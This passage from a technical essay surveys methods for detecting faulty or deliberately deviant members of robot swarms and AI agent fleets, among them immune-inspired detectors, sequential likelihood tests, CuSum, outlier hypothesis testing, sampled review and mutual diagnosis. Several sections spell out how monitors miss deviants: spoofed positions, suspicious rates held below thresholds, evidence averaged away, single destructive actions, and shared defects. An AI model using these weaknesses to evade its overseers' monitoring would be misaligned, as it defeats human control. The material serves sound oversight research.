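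The work each robot does depends mainly on how many neighbours it can sense, so a larger swarm at the same density doesn't need more powerful robots. Adding features is harder, since each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible vectors. Twenty would allow more than a million, so healthy members might rarely have identical vectors.

### Twenty robots, one of them faulty

The main test used 20 simulated robots in a walled arena three metres square. One robot, chosen at random, had a fault. The swarm carried out one of five behaviours. In four of them (gathering together, spreading out, moving as a flock, and homing in on a beacon), every robot followed the same rules. In the fifth, foraging, robots did different jobs at the same time, such as searching, signalling and carrying resources back to a nest.

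Tarapore and colleagues simulated seven types of fault. Three stopped the left wheel, the right wheel or both. Another three made the front proximity sensors, which the robots use to avoid collisions, always report a clear path, always report an obstacle, or return random values. The seventh added large random errors to the robot's measurements of where other robots were. They simulated each combination of fault and behaviour 20 times, for ten minutes each, giving 700 runs in total. The score was the share of time in which the swarm collectively identified the faulty robot.

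On average across the four uniform behaviours, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time for five of the fault types: the three wheel faults, and proximity sensors that always reported an obstacle or gave random values. It did so 55% of the time for proximity sensors that always reported a clear path, and 32% of the time for errors in measuring where others were. Results for these last two faults varied widely, with standard deviations of 36 and 41 percentage points, because they depended heavily on what the swarm was doing. In foraging, the swarm identified the faulty robot 84% of the time for six of the fault types but only 1% of the time for errors in measuring where others were.

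In separate runs with 20 healthy robots, the swarm tolerated its members between 97% and 99% of the time, depending on the behaviour. A false-alarm rate of 1 to 3% is more manageable in a swarm of 20 than in a fleet of thousands. The foraging result is encouraging because the robots were doing different jobs, and a detector that flagged every uncommon job would have raised more false alarms. The robots spent 64% of their time searching, 28% returning to the nest, 6% signalling and 2% collecting resources, yet the swarm tolerated them 98% of the time.

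False alarms also stayed rare when the whole swarm changed its behaviour, for example from gathering to spreading out and later back again. The average share of false positives was at most 1% in every case, whether the robots switched all at once or one by one at intervals of 12.5 or 25 seconds. When the experimenters removed the resource site during foraging, the share rose to 3% while the robots adjusted. The low average for one-by-one switching is a little surprising, because the first robots to change are outliers until others follow. In the 2013 simulations, Tarapore and colleagues had a single agent switch from gathering to spreading out, and its neighbours typically classified it as abnormal for more than half of the remaining time. Averaging over a long run may hide short bursts of false alarms among the early switchers.

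When the robots' clocks were synchronised, the swarm took about 51 seconds to detect a fault. When Tarapore and colleagues shifted each clock by a random amount, about five seconds on average, the swarm took 127 seconds and missed the fault in more of the runs.

### Why some faults went unnoticed

Some faulty robots went undetected because they weren't using the broken part. Robots that were spreading out didn't need to know where the others were, so errors in measuring those positions didn't change how they moved. Foraging robots didn't need this information either while they searched or returned to the nest, which took up 92% of their time. Such a fault does no harm at first, but it can start to matter once the robot is given a different job.

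In other runs the neighbours compensated for the fault. A robot whose proximity sensors always reported a clear path drove too close to the others in a cluster or flock, but they moved out of its way and nothing collided. The fault became noticeable when the robot got stuck against a wall with no neighbours nearby. A flocking robot with errors in its sense of direction also passed as normal, as long as it kept heading roughly the same way as the flock.

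Finally, faulty behaviour could look like a normal response to the situation. When the beacon was near a wall, there wasn't room for every robot around it, so some healthy ones kept drifting in and out of its range. A homing robot with a faulty sense of direction did much the same. The 2013 simulations had produced a more awkward case, in which a faulty agent moved in a straight line while the others tried to form a flock. Healthy agents often joined it, and it then looked like any other member of a flock.

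No detector that observes only from outside can find a fault that has no visible effect. But Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024) found in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* that some of these misses came from the choice of features. They repeated the 20-robot test with the same seven faults and four uniform behaviours, but replaced the immune model with classifiers trained on examples labelled "faulty" or "non-faulty". One version used the same six features, and another used five plain numbers: the speed of each wheel, the distance to the nearest neighbour, the average distance to all neighbours, and the distance travelled.

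Carminati and colleagues scored each method on a combination of precision (the share of flagged robots that are faulty) and the share of faulty robots flagged, with more weight on the latter. The trained classifiers beat the crossregulation detector in 17 of the 28 combinations of fault and behaviour when given the same six features, and in 20 when given plain numbers.

Using plain numbers helped most clearly with a clustering robot whose proximity sensors always reported a clear path. Feature 1 records only whether another robot is within 15 cm, which is true both of a robot that keeps a safe distance and of one that is touching its neighbour. The distance to the nearest neighbour distinguishes the two. So the neighbours' compensation doesn't fully explain why the fault was missed in clusters, because the yes-or-no features had also discarded evidence of it. In a flock, though, all three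 methods did badly on this fault.

The trained classifiers also worked when many robots were faulty. Carminati and colleagues gave each robot a chance of being faulty that ranged from 10% to 90%, and the average score barely changed as this probability varied. The classifiers had learned in training what a fault looked like, so healthy robots no longer had to be in the majority. However, the method needs labelled recordings of faults and a new classifier for each behaviour. The crossregulation detector needs neither, so it could keep working when a swarm switched tasks.

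### Physical robots and gradual wear

All of these results come from simulation. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (2019), Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen tested the approach on seven real robots, using three standard swarm tasks and several types of sensor and motor fault. They report that the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation. The experiment addresses the concern that real sensors would be too noisy for the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method works in larger swarms, since it used only seven robots.

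The injected faults were also sudden, and only one robot had them in the main 2017 test. Real machines often fail slowly as dust collects and parts wear, and all of them wear at once. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) modelled this with up to 20 simulated robots that collected resources and carried them to a base, where the robots were also serviced and recharged. The condition of each motor and sensor started near 1 and fell at random towards 0. The swarm collected the most resources when robots went in for servicing at a condition of 0.7 to 0.8. At 0.3 or below, some robots could no longer get back to the base. O'Keeffe therefore aimed for detection at 0.75.

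O'Keeffe's *artificial antibody model* also comes from immunology. Each robot stores five-second recordings of its own behaviour, which for the motors consist of speed, rate of turning and power use. Every recording has a level x that starts at zero and changes at each update by

Δx = m_self · (1 + k₁ · M) − k₂ · Σ m_j − k₃

Here m_self measures how closely the recording matches the robot's own last 50 seconds, and m_j measures how closely it matches neighbour j's last 50 seconds. M is the recording's best match in a library of earlier detections, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are constants. The robot reports a fault if the level rises above 1 and discards the recording if the level falls below 0. A pattern that a robot keeps repeating pushes the level up, and neighbours that behave in the same way push it down.

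For motor faults in a swarm of ten, O'Keeffe set k₁ to 0.24, k₂ to 0.3 and k₃ to 1.2. The match with any robot's behaviour can be at most 4, and the match with the library at most 1.5. Suppose a recording matches the robot's own behaviour perfectly:

- If no neighbour behaves similarly, the level rises by 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, and the robot reports a fault straight away.
- If three of the nine neighbours match equally well, it changes by 4 − 3.6 − 1.2 = −0.8, and the robot discards the recording.
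- If the library also holds a perfect match, that adds 1.44. The level then rises by 0.64, and the robot reports a fault after two updates.

The library therefore allows the model to detect a fault that several robots share, which comparison alone would miss. But the calculation runs on the robot being examined, so it would not detect a robot whose processor had died, or one that withheld the result, unless the neighbours ran the same calculation on its broadcast data.

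O'Keeffe first let one robot wear out among nine whose condition stayed above 0.75. Without a library, the model typically detected motor wear at a condition between 0.40 and 0.53, later than intended but usually before the robot was stranded. With a library built from its own earlier detections, the model detected the wear earlier, at between 0.54 and 0.60. The median false-positive rate was zero in all these tests. For sensors, a library built in two rounds allowed detection at a condition as high as 0.74, but in other experiments it also set off many brief false alarms. When a model learns from its own detections, the range of behaviour it classes as faulty can gradually widen until it includes the behaviour of healthy robots.

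The model kept working with up to five of the ten robots wearing out at once. With six or more, false alarms increased, particularly when the model had a library. According to O'Keeffe, this happened because worn robots behave alike, so each makes the others look normal, and because a robot in good condition becomes the outlier once most of the swarm is worn. Even so, in foraging trials where every robot was wearing out, swarms that used the model collected 70% to 97% as much as they did with ideally timed servicing.

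### A robot that deviates on purpose

Unlike a robot with a worn motor, the misbehaving robots in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) try to avoid detection. They belong to a swarm that has to keep watch over an area. Every three seconds, the robots in the swarm tell each other their positions. Each one is responsible for the part of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot, and moves towards the centre of that part. Repeating this spreads the swarm evenly.

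An antagonist can exploit the rule just by moving. As it approaches a spot it wants to control, the boundaries shift and the other robots move away. In the end it is the only one watching that spot, so whatever happens there goes unreported. Wenger and colleagues gave it several ways of getting there:

- The *brute-force* robot drives straight to the spot.
- The *sneaky* robot behaves normally until it is almost in its proper place, then creeps towards the spot in small steps.
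- The *Weibull* robot, named after a probability distribution, still moves towards a centre but gives extra weight to points near the spot, so each step is a compromise. There was also a more aggressive version.
- The *spoofing* robot drives straight to the spot while reporting positions that a normal robot would have had. It reports its true position once it arrives, because the others give way only to a robot they believe is there.

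The detector is a *normalising flow*, a neural network that learns how likely each possible value of something is. Wenger and colleagues trained it on 350 simulated deployments in which every robot behaved normally. It estimates how probable a robot's latest move was, given the directions and distances to the other robots and to the edges of the area. Unlike the crossregulation detector, it takes its standard of normal behaviour from earlier simulations, not from what the neighbours are doing at the time. The neighbours' positions still affect which moves count as normal.

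Wenger and colleagues compared three rules for combining many moves into one verdict on a robot. The simplest flags a robot as soon as the probability of one move falls below a threshold. If 5% of normal moves fall below it, and moves are independent, a normal robot that makes 20 moves has a 64% chance of a false alarm. Another rule counts the improbable moves and flags a robot if the binomial distribution makes that many unlikely for a normal robot. This works better, but a normal robot averages one improbable move in 20, so the rule misses the spoofing robot, whose only improbable move is the sudden jump to its true position.

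The most reliable rule averages the logarithm of the estimated probability density over all of a robot's moves. This logarithm is very negative for an extremely improbable move, so one such move can lower the average sharply. For example, if normal moves score around 6 and a single jump scores −100, the average over 20 moves falls from around 6 to 0.7.

In 1,000 simulated runs for each type of antagonist, with one antagonist per run, the detector using this rule caught at least 80% of the antagonists of every type and flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. Wenger and colleagues also ran 206 trials with groups of three to five real robots, in which the detector caught a slightly smaller share of antagonists. The spoofing robot's jump was shorter in the smaller test area, and the detector sometimes missed it.

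Antagonists whose moves stayed closer to normal were harder to catch, and two of the failures would be worrying with a patient opponent. In one, an aggressive Weibull robot triggered the detector early on, but averaging let it escape detection because it then made enough normal moves to bring its average back above the threshold. Those normal moves may also have kept it from taking its target. When Wenger and colleagues left out the antagonists of this type that failed to take control, the share detected rose from 88% to 96%. In the other failure, a Weibull robot happened to start in a good position and could keep control of the spot with almost normal moves, which left very little for the detector to find.

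The response to a detection can be simple. In one demonstration, as soon as the detector flagged an antagonist, the normal robots ignored its position when spreading out, and one of them moved to cover the antagonist's target position.

### When the majority is wrong, or merely different

The crossregulation detector treats whatever most members do as correct. O'Keeffe's model does the same when it has no library. Wenger and colleagues build this assumption into the training data, where normal means whatever the simulated healthy robots usually did. Carminati and colleagues largely avoid it, but only because someone has labelled the faults.

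The assumption can fail because most members are faulty. O'Keeffe tested this in a swarm of ten robots by suddenly cutting the motor condition of one to ten of them to two-thirds of its starting value. As more robots were damaged, the model without a library detected a smaller share of the damage, and it mostly tolerated damage that affected most of the swarm. O'Keeffe points out that this can be useful if, say, rough ground slows every robot and nothing needs repair. But the model also tends to tolerate a defect that all the robots share, and a flaw in the shared weights of an AI fleet would be such a defect.

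The assumption can also fail when a healthy member is in an unusual position. In two of the 2017 flocking runs with no faulty robots, between one and five robots started far from the rest. They wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock, which all the others had joined within 30 seconds. The swarm flagged the latecomers. Something similar happened in the 2013 simulations when 18 of 20 agents gathered in one large cluster and the other two formed a stable pair elsewhere. The pair followed the same rules but had fewer neighbours, so the agents in the cluster classified them as abnormal. An AI instance with a rare but legitimate job could stand out in the same way, for example if it were the only one an operator had told to delete old files.

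Tarapore and colleagues argue that the detector was right about the pair in a sense, because the two agents were behaving differently from the rest, though they weren't faulty. To distinguish faulty agents from merely unusual ones, they suggest a further layer that puts each flagged agent through tests designed for its task, which the pair would presumably have passed.

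## False alarms and detection time in large populations

Tarapore and colleagues suggest giving every flagged member a further round of tests, which is practical only if the detector doesn't flag too many. Suppose it catches a deviant member 89% of the time and flags 2% of normal members, roughly as it did in the swarm of 20 simulated robots.

If one of the 20 is deviant, the *base rate*, meaning the share of members that really are misbehaving, is 5%. Bayes' rule then gives the precision, the share of flagged members that are deviant:

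precision = (0.89 × 0.05) / (0.89 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.0445 / 0.0635 ≈ 70%

With one deviant among 10,000 members, the base rate is 0.0001:

precision = (0.89 × 0.0001) / (0.89 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) = 0.000089 / 0.020087 ≈ 0.4%

The operator has about 200 false alarms to look into, and there is an 11% chance that the deviant isn't among the flagged members. A detector that never missed a deviant would raise precision only from 0.44% to 0.50%.

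Precision is low because deviants are rare, not because the group is large. If one member in 20 were deviant, a fleet of 10,000 would contain 500 deviants and precision would be 70% again. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that watches for break-ins to computer systems, arguing that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the problem persists, and says the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time never became viable because they couldn't get their false-alarm rate below about one in a thousand. Even that rate would mean ten false alarms among 10,000 members and a precision of 8%. For half of the flags to be right, the rate would have to be about one in 11,000.

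### Adding up evidence

No single check is likely to be that good, but an operator can watch a member for many steps and combine the evidence. The usual method is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the member's record would be if the member were deviant than if it were normal.

Suppose a normal agent does something suspicious, such as opening a file unrelated to its task, in 1% of its steps, and a deviant does so in 5%. Each agent's likelihood ratio starts at 1. A suspicious step multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The operator flags the agent when the ratio reaches a chosen threshold. Statisticians call this a *sequential test* because it can stop after any step.

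For a normal agent, the average multiplier is exactly 1, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1. Its ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in N chance of ever reaching N. So if the operator sets the threshold at N in a fleet of N agents, the expected number of false alarms is at most one, however long monitoring lasts.

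For a deviant, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between deviant and normal behaviour. In this example it is

D = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

in units called nats, which go with natural logarithms. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln N, so detection takes about (ln N)/D steps.

| Members, one of them deviant | False alarms from a single check | Precision of a single check | Steps to detection with threshold N |
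|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 70% | 73 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 223 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.004% | 335 |

The population in the last row is 50,000 times that in the first, yet detection takes less than five times as long. Over 223 steps, a deviant does about 11 suspicious things and a normal agent about two, a much clearer difference than in any single step.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that, if the steps are independent, no test with the same limit on false alarms can have a shorter average detection time than this formula gives. The true average is a little longer because the last suspicious step usually makes the ratio overshoot the threshold. Here the overshoot adds at most 39 steps.

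If a fleet has one real deviant and one expected false alarm, only about half of the flags are right. Raising the threshold from N to 100N cuts the expected number of false alarms to 0.01 and adds only about 112 steps to the detection time, whatever the size of the fleet.

A limit of one false alarm may also be the wrong target. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) distinguishes the expected number of false detections from the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of detections that are false. If 100 agents have gone wrong, an operator may accept five false alarms to find them sooner. One procedure in the paper uses this idea by lowering the threshold for other members when the evidence against several is strong.

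### When the trouble starts late

An agent may behave normally for a long time before it reads a planted instruction. The simple ratio is then slow to detect deviance, because its logarithm falls by about 0.025 per step while the agent is normal. After 2,000 normal steps, the logarithm is about −49. If an agent in a fleet of 10,000 then turned deviant, the operator would need about 1,400 more steps to flag it.

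The standard remedy is the cumulative sum, or *CuSum*, which E. S. Page proposed for industrial quality control. It never lets the logarithm fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(probability of step n if deviant / probability if normal))

The operator raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the theory. If the operator knows both distributions, no other rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay.

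The drawback is that every normal member will eventually cause a false alarm, because its W never falls too low to reach the threshold later. The average wait for a false alarm is at least eᵇ steps, so the threshold b has to allow for the length of the run as well as the number of agents. Ten thousand agents taking 1,000 steps each take a total of ten million steps. Setting b to ln(10,000,000), about 16, keeps the expected number of false alarms over the whole run to about one, and detection then takes about 390 steps after an agent starts misbehaving.

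### What breaks when tasks differ

These figures assume that steps are independent, that the operator knows how often normal and deviant agents do suspicious things, and that all normal agents do them equally often. Fleets of AI agents are likely to violate all three.

Suspicious steps often come in runs. A normal agent might try a blocked command six times in a row because it doesn't understand the error message. The test treats these as six separate pieces of evidence and multiplies the ratio by 5⁶, or 15,625, which is enough for a false alarm in a fleet of 10,000. If steps were independent, the probability of six suspicious ones in a row would be one in a trillion.

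Dependence between agents is a smaller problem. If many of them read the same odd web page, their false alarms will arrive together, but the expected number of false alarms is still at most one, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related.

Differences between jobs are harder to deal with. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio rises for any agent that takes suspicious actions in more than 2.5% of its steps. An agent whose legitimate job involves such actions in 4% of its steps will cross the threshold of 10,000 after about 370 steps on average. If 500 agents have such jobs, the operator will eventually get about 500 false alarms. A deviant that keeps its rate below 2.5% will probably escape, even if it takes nearly 25 suspicious actions in every 1,000 steps.

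The operator could instead treat every rate from 1% to 4% as normal. Agrawal and colleagues show that the detection time then depends on the divergence from the nearest kind of normal behaviour. The divergence between 5% and 4% is only 0.0012 nats, so detection in a fleet of 10,000 takes at least 7,600 steps instead of 223.

A sequential test also requires estimates of the probabilities it compares. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) applies such a test to AI agents, using a separate model, the verifier, to score an agent's work after each step. The ratio compares how probable the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. The limit on false alarms is exact if the operator knows this ratio, but estimating it from a sample of labelled runs gives a weaker guarantee that holds only with high probability over that sample (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026).

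This weakness matters more in a large fleet because the permitted error is smaller. To be 95% confident that fewer than one normal run in 10,000 causes a false alarm, an operator would need to test about 30,000 normal runs and see no false alarms.

### Finding the odd one out without knowing what is normal

The crossregulation detector relied on the idea that a large fleet can itself supply the missing description of normal behaviour, but it had no mathematical guarantee. *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) presents a test with such a guarantee.

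The problem involves M sequences of n observations each. In a fleet, each sequence would be one agent's record. One sequence follows an outlier distribution, and all the others share a typical distribution. The tester knows neither distribution and has no training data. The two distributions can be anything, as long as they differ and every value possible under one is also possible under the other.

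The test treats each member in turn as the suspect. It sets the suspect aside, averages the observed frequencies of the others, and adds up how far each of the others is from that average. The outlier is the suspect whose removal leaves the rest most alike:

outlier = the i that minimises Σ D(γⱼ ‖ γ̄₋ᵢ), summed over all j other than i

Here γⱼ is the list of frequencies in member j's record, γ̄₋ᵢ is the average of these lists over all members except i, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

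If three agents take suspicious actions in 1%, 1% and 5% of their steps, setting aside the third leaves two agents with identical rates and a score of 0. Setting aside either of the others leaves rates of 1% and 5%, which average 3%, and the score is 0.009 + 0.006 = 0.015. The third agent is the outlier because setting it aside gives the lowest score. With only two agents, the outlier could not be identified because it could be either one.

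Li and colleagues prove that, for any M of three or more, the probability of naming the wrong member falls exponentially as the records get longer, whatever the two distributions are. This surprised them because the same guarantee is impossible for some closely related problems, such as deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution.

A larger population size M helps because the other members serve as a sample of normal behaviour. If the wrong member of three is chosen as the suspect, the average of the other two is half deviant, whereas in a population of 10,000 one deviant hardly affects the average. As M grows, the rate at which errors disappear approaches the best possible rate for a tester who knows both the normal and deviant distributions.

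*Universal Sequential Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (Li and colleagues, 2014) gives a sequential version, and *Large Deviations for Universal Sequential Outlier Hypothesis Testing* (Diao and Zhou, 2024) derives the exact rate for one outlier. In the example of 1% against 5%, the rate is 0.015 per step for three members and 0.037 for 20. As M grows, it approaches 0.041, the divergence computed earlier for an operator who knew both rates. Reducing the chance of naming the wrong member to one in 10,000 would take about 615 steps with three members, 247 with 20 and 223 in the limit.

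Unfortunately, these step counts are far too optimistic for a real fleet. The rates hold when M stays fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards zero. To guarantee an error below β when each step is either suspicious or ordinary, Diao and Zhou's test waits until k times the score exceeds

ln(1/β) + 2(M + 1) × ln(k + 1)

where k is the number of steps so far. The second term grows with the number of members and soon dominates. With 20 members, the test needs about 10,700 steps instead of 247, and with 10,000 members it needs several million. Much of this is a safety margin that the proof requires, and a lower threshold might work well in practice, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

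### Tests for more members than steps

*Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing via Mean- and Median-Based Tests* (Geiger, Koch and colleagues, 2026) fits fleets better because it covers groups where the number of members grows faster than the length of their records. Its mean-based test averages the frequencies of all members, outliers included, and flags the members furthest from that average. This simple test reaches the same best possible rate as long as the share of outliers shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

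The new test is also much faster to compute. The original test, extended to several outliers, has to try every possible set of suspects, and there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten agents out of 10,000. The new test only scores each agent once and sorts the scores. However, it assumes that the operator knows how many outliers there are.

When outliers form a fixed share of the group, they pull the average towards themselves, so Geiger and colleagues use the median instead. They simulated 500 sequences of 250 observations, where each observation took one of five values and between 5% and 50% of the sequences were outliers. The average performed worst except when there were few outliers.

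The median has its own weakness, which is that it becomes more accurate only with longer records, not with more agents. For example, if normal agents do something suspicious in 1% of steps, most of them will have done nothing suspicious after 50 steps. The median rate is then zero, which makes any suspicious action seem impossible for a normal agent, even though roughly 40% of normal agents have taken at least one.

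An operator usually doesn't know whether there is an outlier. Li and colleagues prove that once "no outlier" is a possible answer, no test can make the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed outlier both fall exponentially for every pair of distributions, even if the tester knows what is normal, because an outlier may be arbitrarily close to normal. Their adjusted test names an outlier only if the most suspicious agent stands out from the others by a clear margin. The probability of missing an outlier then still falls exponentially, while the probability of a false alarm falls to zero more slowly. If there may be several outliers, each deviating differently, and their number is unknown, no test can guarantee even that the probability of naming the wrong set falls exponentially. This would apply to agents that went wrong for unrelated reasons.

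*Exponentially Consistent Low-Complexity Outlier Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Sequences* (Zhu and Zhou, 2026) presents a test for an unknown number of outliers that all deviate in the same way, using continuous measurements such as the time an agent spends on each step. The test compares every pair of members, which takes about 50 million comparisons in a fleet of 10,000, and reports no outliers if the largest difference is below a threshold. Otherwise it picks a member at random, finds the one least like it, assigns everyone else to whichever of the two they resemble more, and declares the smaller group to be the outliers. The largest of 50 million differences can be big by chance, so a threshold that works for 20 members could cause constant false alarms for 10,000.

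All of these tests assume that normal members behave alike. In *Exponentially Consistent Low Complexity Tests for Outlier Hypothesis Testing with Distribution Uncertainty*, Diao, Wang and Zhou (2025) relax this assumption by letting each member's distribution lie anywhere within a distance δ of a typical or an outlying centre. They require the smallest possible difference between an outlier and a normal member to be larger than the largest possible difference within either group, and state that otherwise no test can identify the outliers reliably. For centres at 1% and 5%, δ must be less than one percentage point. A fleet in which some agents write code, others answer customers and others delete old files would probably fail this condition.

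Sorting agents by task before comparing them would help, and the loss from using smaller groups may be modest. By Diao and Zhou's formula, a group of 20 achieves 90% of the rate of an unlimited group. The operator still has to set the threshold for the whole fleet to limit the total number of false alarms.

### Reviewing only some of the steps

The calculations so far assume that the operator sees every step. If judging a step takes a person or an expensive model, the operator may be able to review only a random 1%. The calculation is then the same as for re-running a sample of messages. Reviewers have a 1% chance of catching an agent that takes a single bad step and about a 39% chance if it takes 50. The latter falls to 33% if they recognise only 80% of the bad steps they review. To have a 95% chance of catching an agent with 50 bad steps, the operator would have to review nearly 6% of all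 steps, even if reviewers recognised every bad step they saw.

Sampling is better at revealing that a fleet has a problem than at finding every agent involved. If ten agents each take 50 bad steps, a 1% sample of steps has a 99% chance of exposing at least one of them, but on average it exposes only about four.

Choosing which steps to review can also speed up detection. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule in which the reviewer watches one member at a time, moving to the next when the current member's CuSum returns to zero and raising an alarm if it reaches the threshold. Most normal agents need only one step of review, because their first step is ordinary and the sum immediately returns to zero. The reviewer spends longer on an agent that does something suspicious.

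In the earlier example, there is one deviant among 10,000 agents and enough reviewers to watch 100 agents at a time, which is 1% of all steps. If the reviewers spread their effort at random and add up the evidence on each agent, they need about 223 reviews of the deviant, which takes about 22,300 steps of its running time. If they use the rule of following suspicious agents, detection takes roughly 4,200 steps on average, with about one false alarm along the way. The reviewers will usually pass over the deviant many times before they see it do something suspicious.

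Neither approach helps much against a deviant that does all its harm in one action, such as erasing a company's backups. The operator has no later evidence to accumulate and has to judge the action on its own. If normal agents take a certain kind of action more than once in ten million steps, a check that flags it will cause more than one false alarm on average in a run of that length. Even a correct alarm will be too late unless the check runs before the action takes effect.

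## Members that test, vote on and penalise one another

Reviewing even 1% of a large fleet's steps takes many reviewers. The members could do this work, since they are already running, their number grows with the fleet, and they often see what the others do. But a faulty member may report a healthy one as faulty, or another faulty one as healthy. The crossregulation detector took the majority of its robots' votes. Other methods give a more exact limit on how many false reports a group can tolerate, or reduce the influence of members that send them.

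### Units that test one another

Engineers first worked on this problem for computers. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, considered a machine made of units that can test one another and report "healthy" or "faulty". Their model, called the PMC model after their initials, assumes that a healthy unit always reports correctly, while a faulty unit may report either result, whatever the true state of the unit it tests. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* that this makes a faulty unit Byzantine in today's terms. An outside observer collects all the reports and tries to work out which units are faulty.

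Suppose that five units, A to E, form a ring in which each tests the next, and that only C is faulty.

| Tester | Unit under test | Report |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Healthy |
| B | C | Faulty |
| C | D | Could be either |
| D | E | Healthy |
| E | A | Healthy |

If the observer knows that at most one unit is faulty, it can conclude from these reports that C is the faulty one. A "faulty" report always involves a faulty unit, as tester or as the unit under test, because a healthy tester never gives one about a healthy unit. If C reports D as faulty, there are two such reports, and C is the only unit involved in both, so C is faulty. If C reports D as healthy, the only "faulty" report is B's about C, so either B or C is faulty. If it were B, A would be healthy and would have reported B as faulty, but A reported B as healthy, so the faulty unit is C.

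With the same ring, the observer can't always identify two faulty units. If C and D are both faulty and both report "healthy", the observer gets reports that could also occur if only C were faulty. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) quotes a general rule that Dahbura and Masson proved in 1984. An observer can tell two possible sets of faulty units apart if and only if some unit outside both sets tests a unit that belongs to just one of them. The sets {C} and {C, D} differ only in D, and the only unit that tests D is C, which is in both sets. If each unit tests the next two instead of one, B also tests D, and B's report distinguishes the two sets. Those ten tests are enough to identify any two faulty units among the five.

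Preparata and colleagues proved that identifying up to t faulty units from a single set of reports requires at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others. With only 2t units, half could be faulty and report one another as healthy and the healthy half as faulty. The healthy units would report the reverse, and an observer couldn't tell which half was faulty. If only t − 1 others tested a unit, all of those testers could be faulty, and the observer would have no reliable report on it.

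These requirements are not always sufficient. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that they are sufficient when no two units test each other, and also worked out the conditions for systems in which some units test each other.

### How many tests a large group needs

Assigning t testers to each of N members, where t is the maximum number of faulty members, takes N × t tests. For a fleet of 10,000 with up to 100 faulty members, that is a million tests, compared with about 100 million if every member tests every other and 10,000 in a ring where each member tests the next.

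The ring can handle more faulty units than the five-unit example suggests if the operator is willing to find them one at a time. With two faulty units in the ring of five, the observer can always identify at least one of them, replace it and run the tests again. Preparata and colleagues give a formula for how large a ring has to be for this to work. A ring of N units can have up to about 2√N faulty ones, and for 10,000 units the exact limit is 197. The drawback is that this takes repeated rounds of testing, during which the remaining faulty units keep working.

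Choosing each test in the light of earlier results can do better still. Chen (2026), in *Backtracking Candidate Elimination*, gives a short method for finding one unit that is certainly healthy, provided that more than half of them are. The observer keeps one unit as a candidate and goes through the others in turn:

1. The candidate and the next unit test each other.
2. If both report "healthy", they are either both healthy or both faulty. The observer keeps the candidate and puts the new unit in reserve.
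3. Otherwise at least one of them is faulty. The observer sets both aside and takes a new candidate from the reserve, or the next unit in line if the reserve is empty.

Every pair set aside contains at least one faulty unit, so these pairs can't use up a healthy majority. The units left at the end are all of one kind, so they must be healthy. For example, suppose the third, fourth and fifth of seven units are faulty. The method sets aside the first with the third, the second with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth, leaving the seventh after four tests.

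Chen's method finds a healthy unit in at most N − 1 tests. That unit can then test all the others, including healthy ones set aside during the search, in another N − 1. A fleet of 10,000 therefore needs fewer than 20,000 tests, even if 4,999 members are faulty. However, the search for the healthy unit runs one test at a time. An older textbook method tests pairs in parallel and keeps one unit from each pair that agrees. It needs about the same number of tests but only 14 rounds.

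These methods mainly rely on the assumption that most units are healthy. If half or more are faulty, the faulty ones can imitate the healthy ones perfectly, and Chen notes that no algorithm can verify the assumption from the tests.

Members that monitor one another without a central observer must also share what they find. Duarte and colleagues describe a ring scheme that needs at most N tests but up to N rounds before every healthy member learns of a fault. With 10,000 members and one round a minute, that could take almost a week. A hierarchical scheme uses about N log₂ N tests, or 133,000, and takes at most (log₂ N)² rounds, or about three hours. An operator who collects the reports centrally avoids most of this delay.

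### Who can test whom

In a robot swarm, members can usually test only those nearby. *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* (2015) shows that if the links form a grid, or any other network that can be drawn on a flat surface without links crossing, it may be impossible to identify even one truthful member, even when a very high share are truthful. A fairly small number of corrupt members can cut such a network into isolated groups, and the observer can't tell which groups to believe.

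The result is much better for strong *expanders*, networks in which every sizeable group has many links to the rest. An observer can then identify most of the truthful and most of the corrupt members even if the truthful outnumber the corrupt by only one. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) adds that a random network is good enough if each member has a large but constant number of links, even if the corrupt members coordinate their reports. So the number of tests per member needn't grow with the fleet if the operator can accept a few mistakes.

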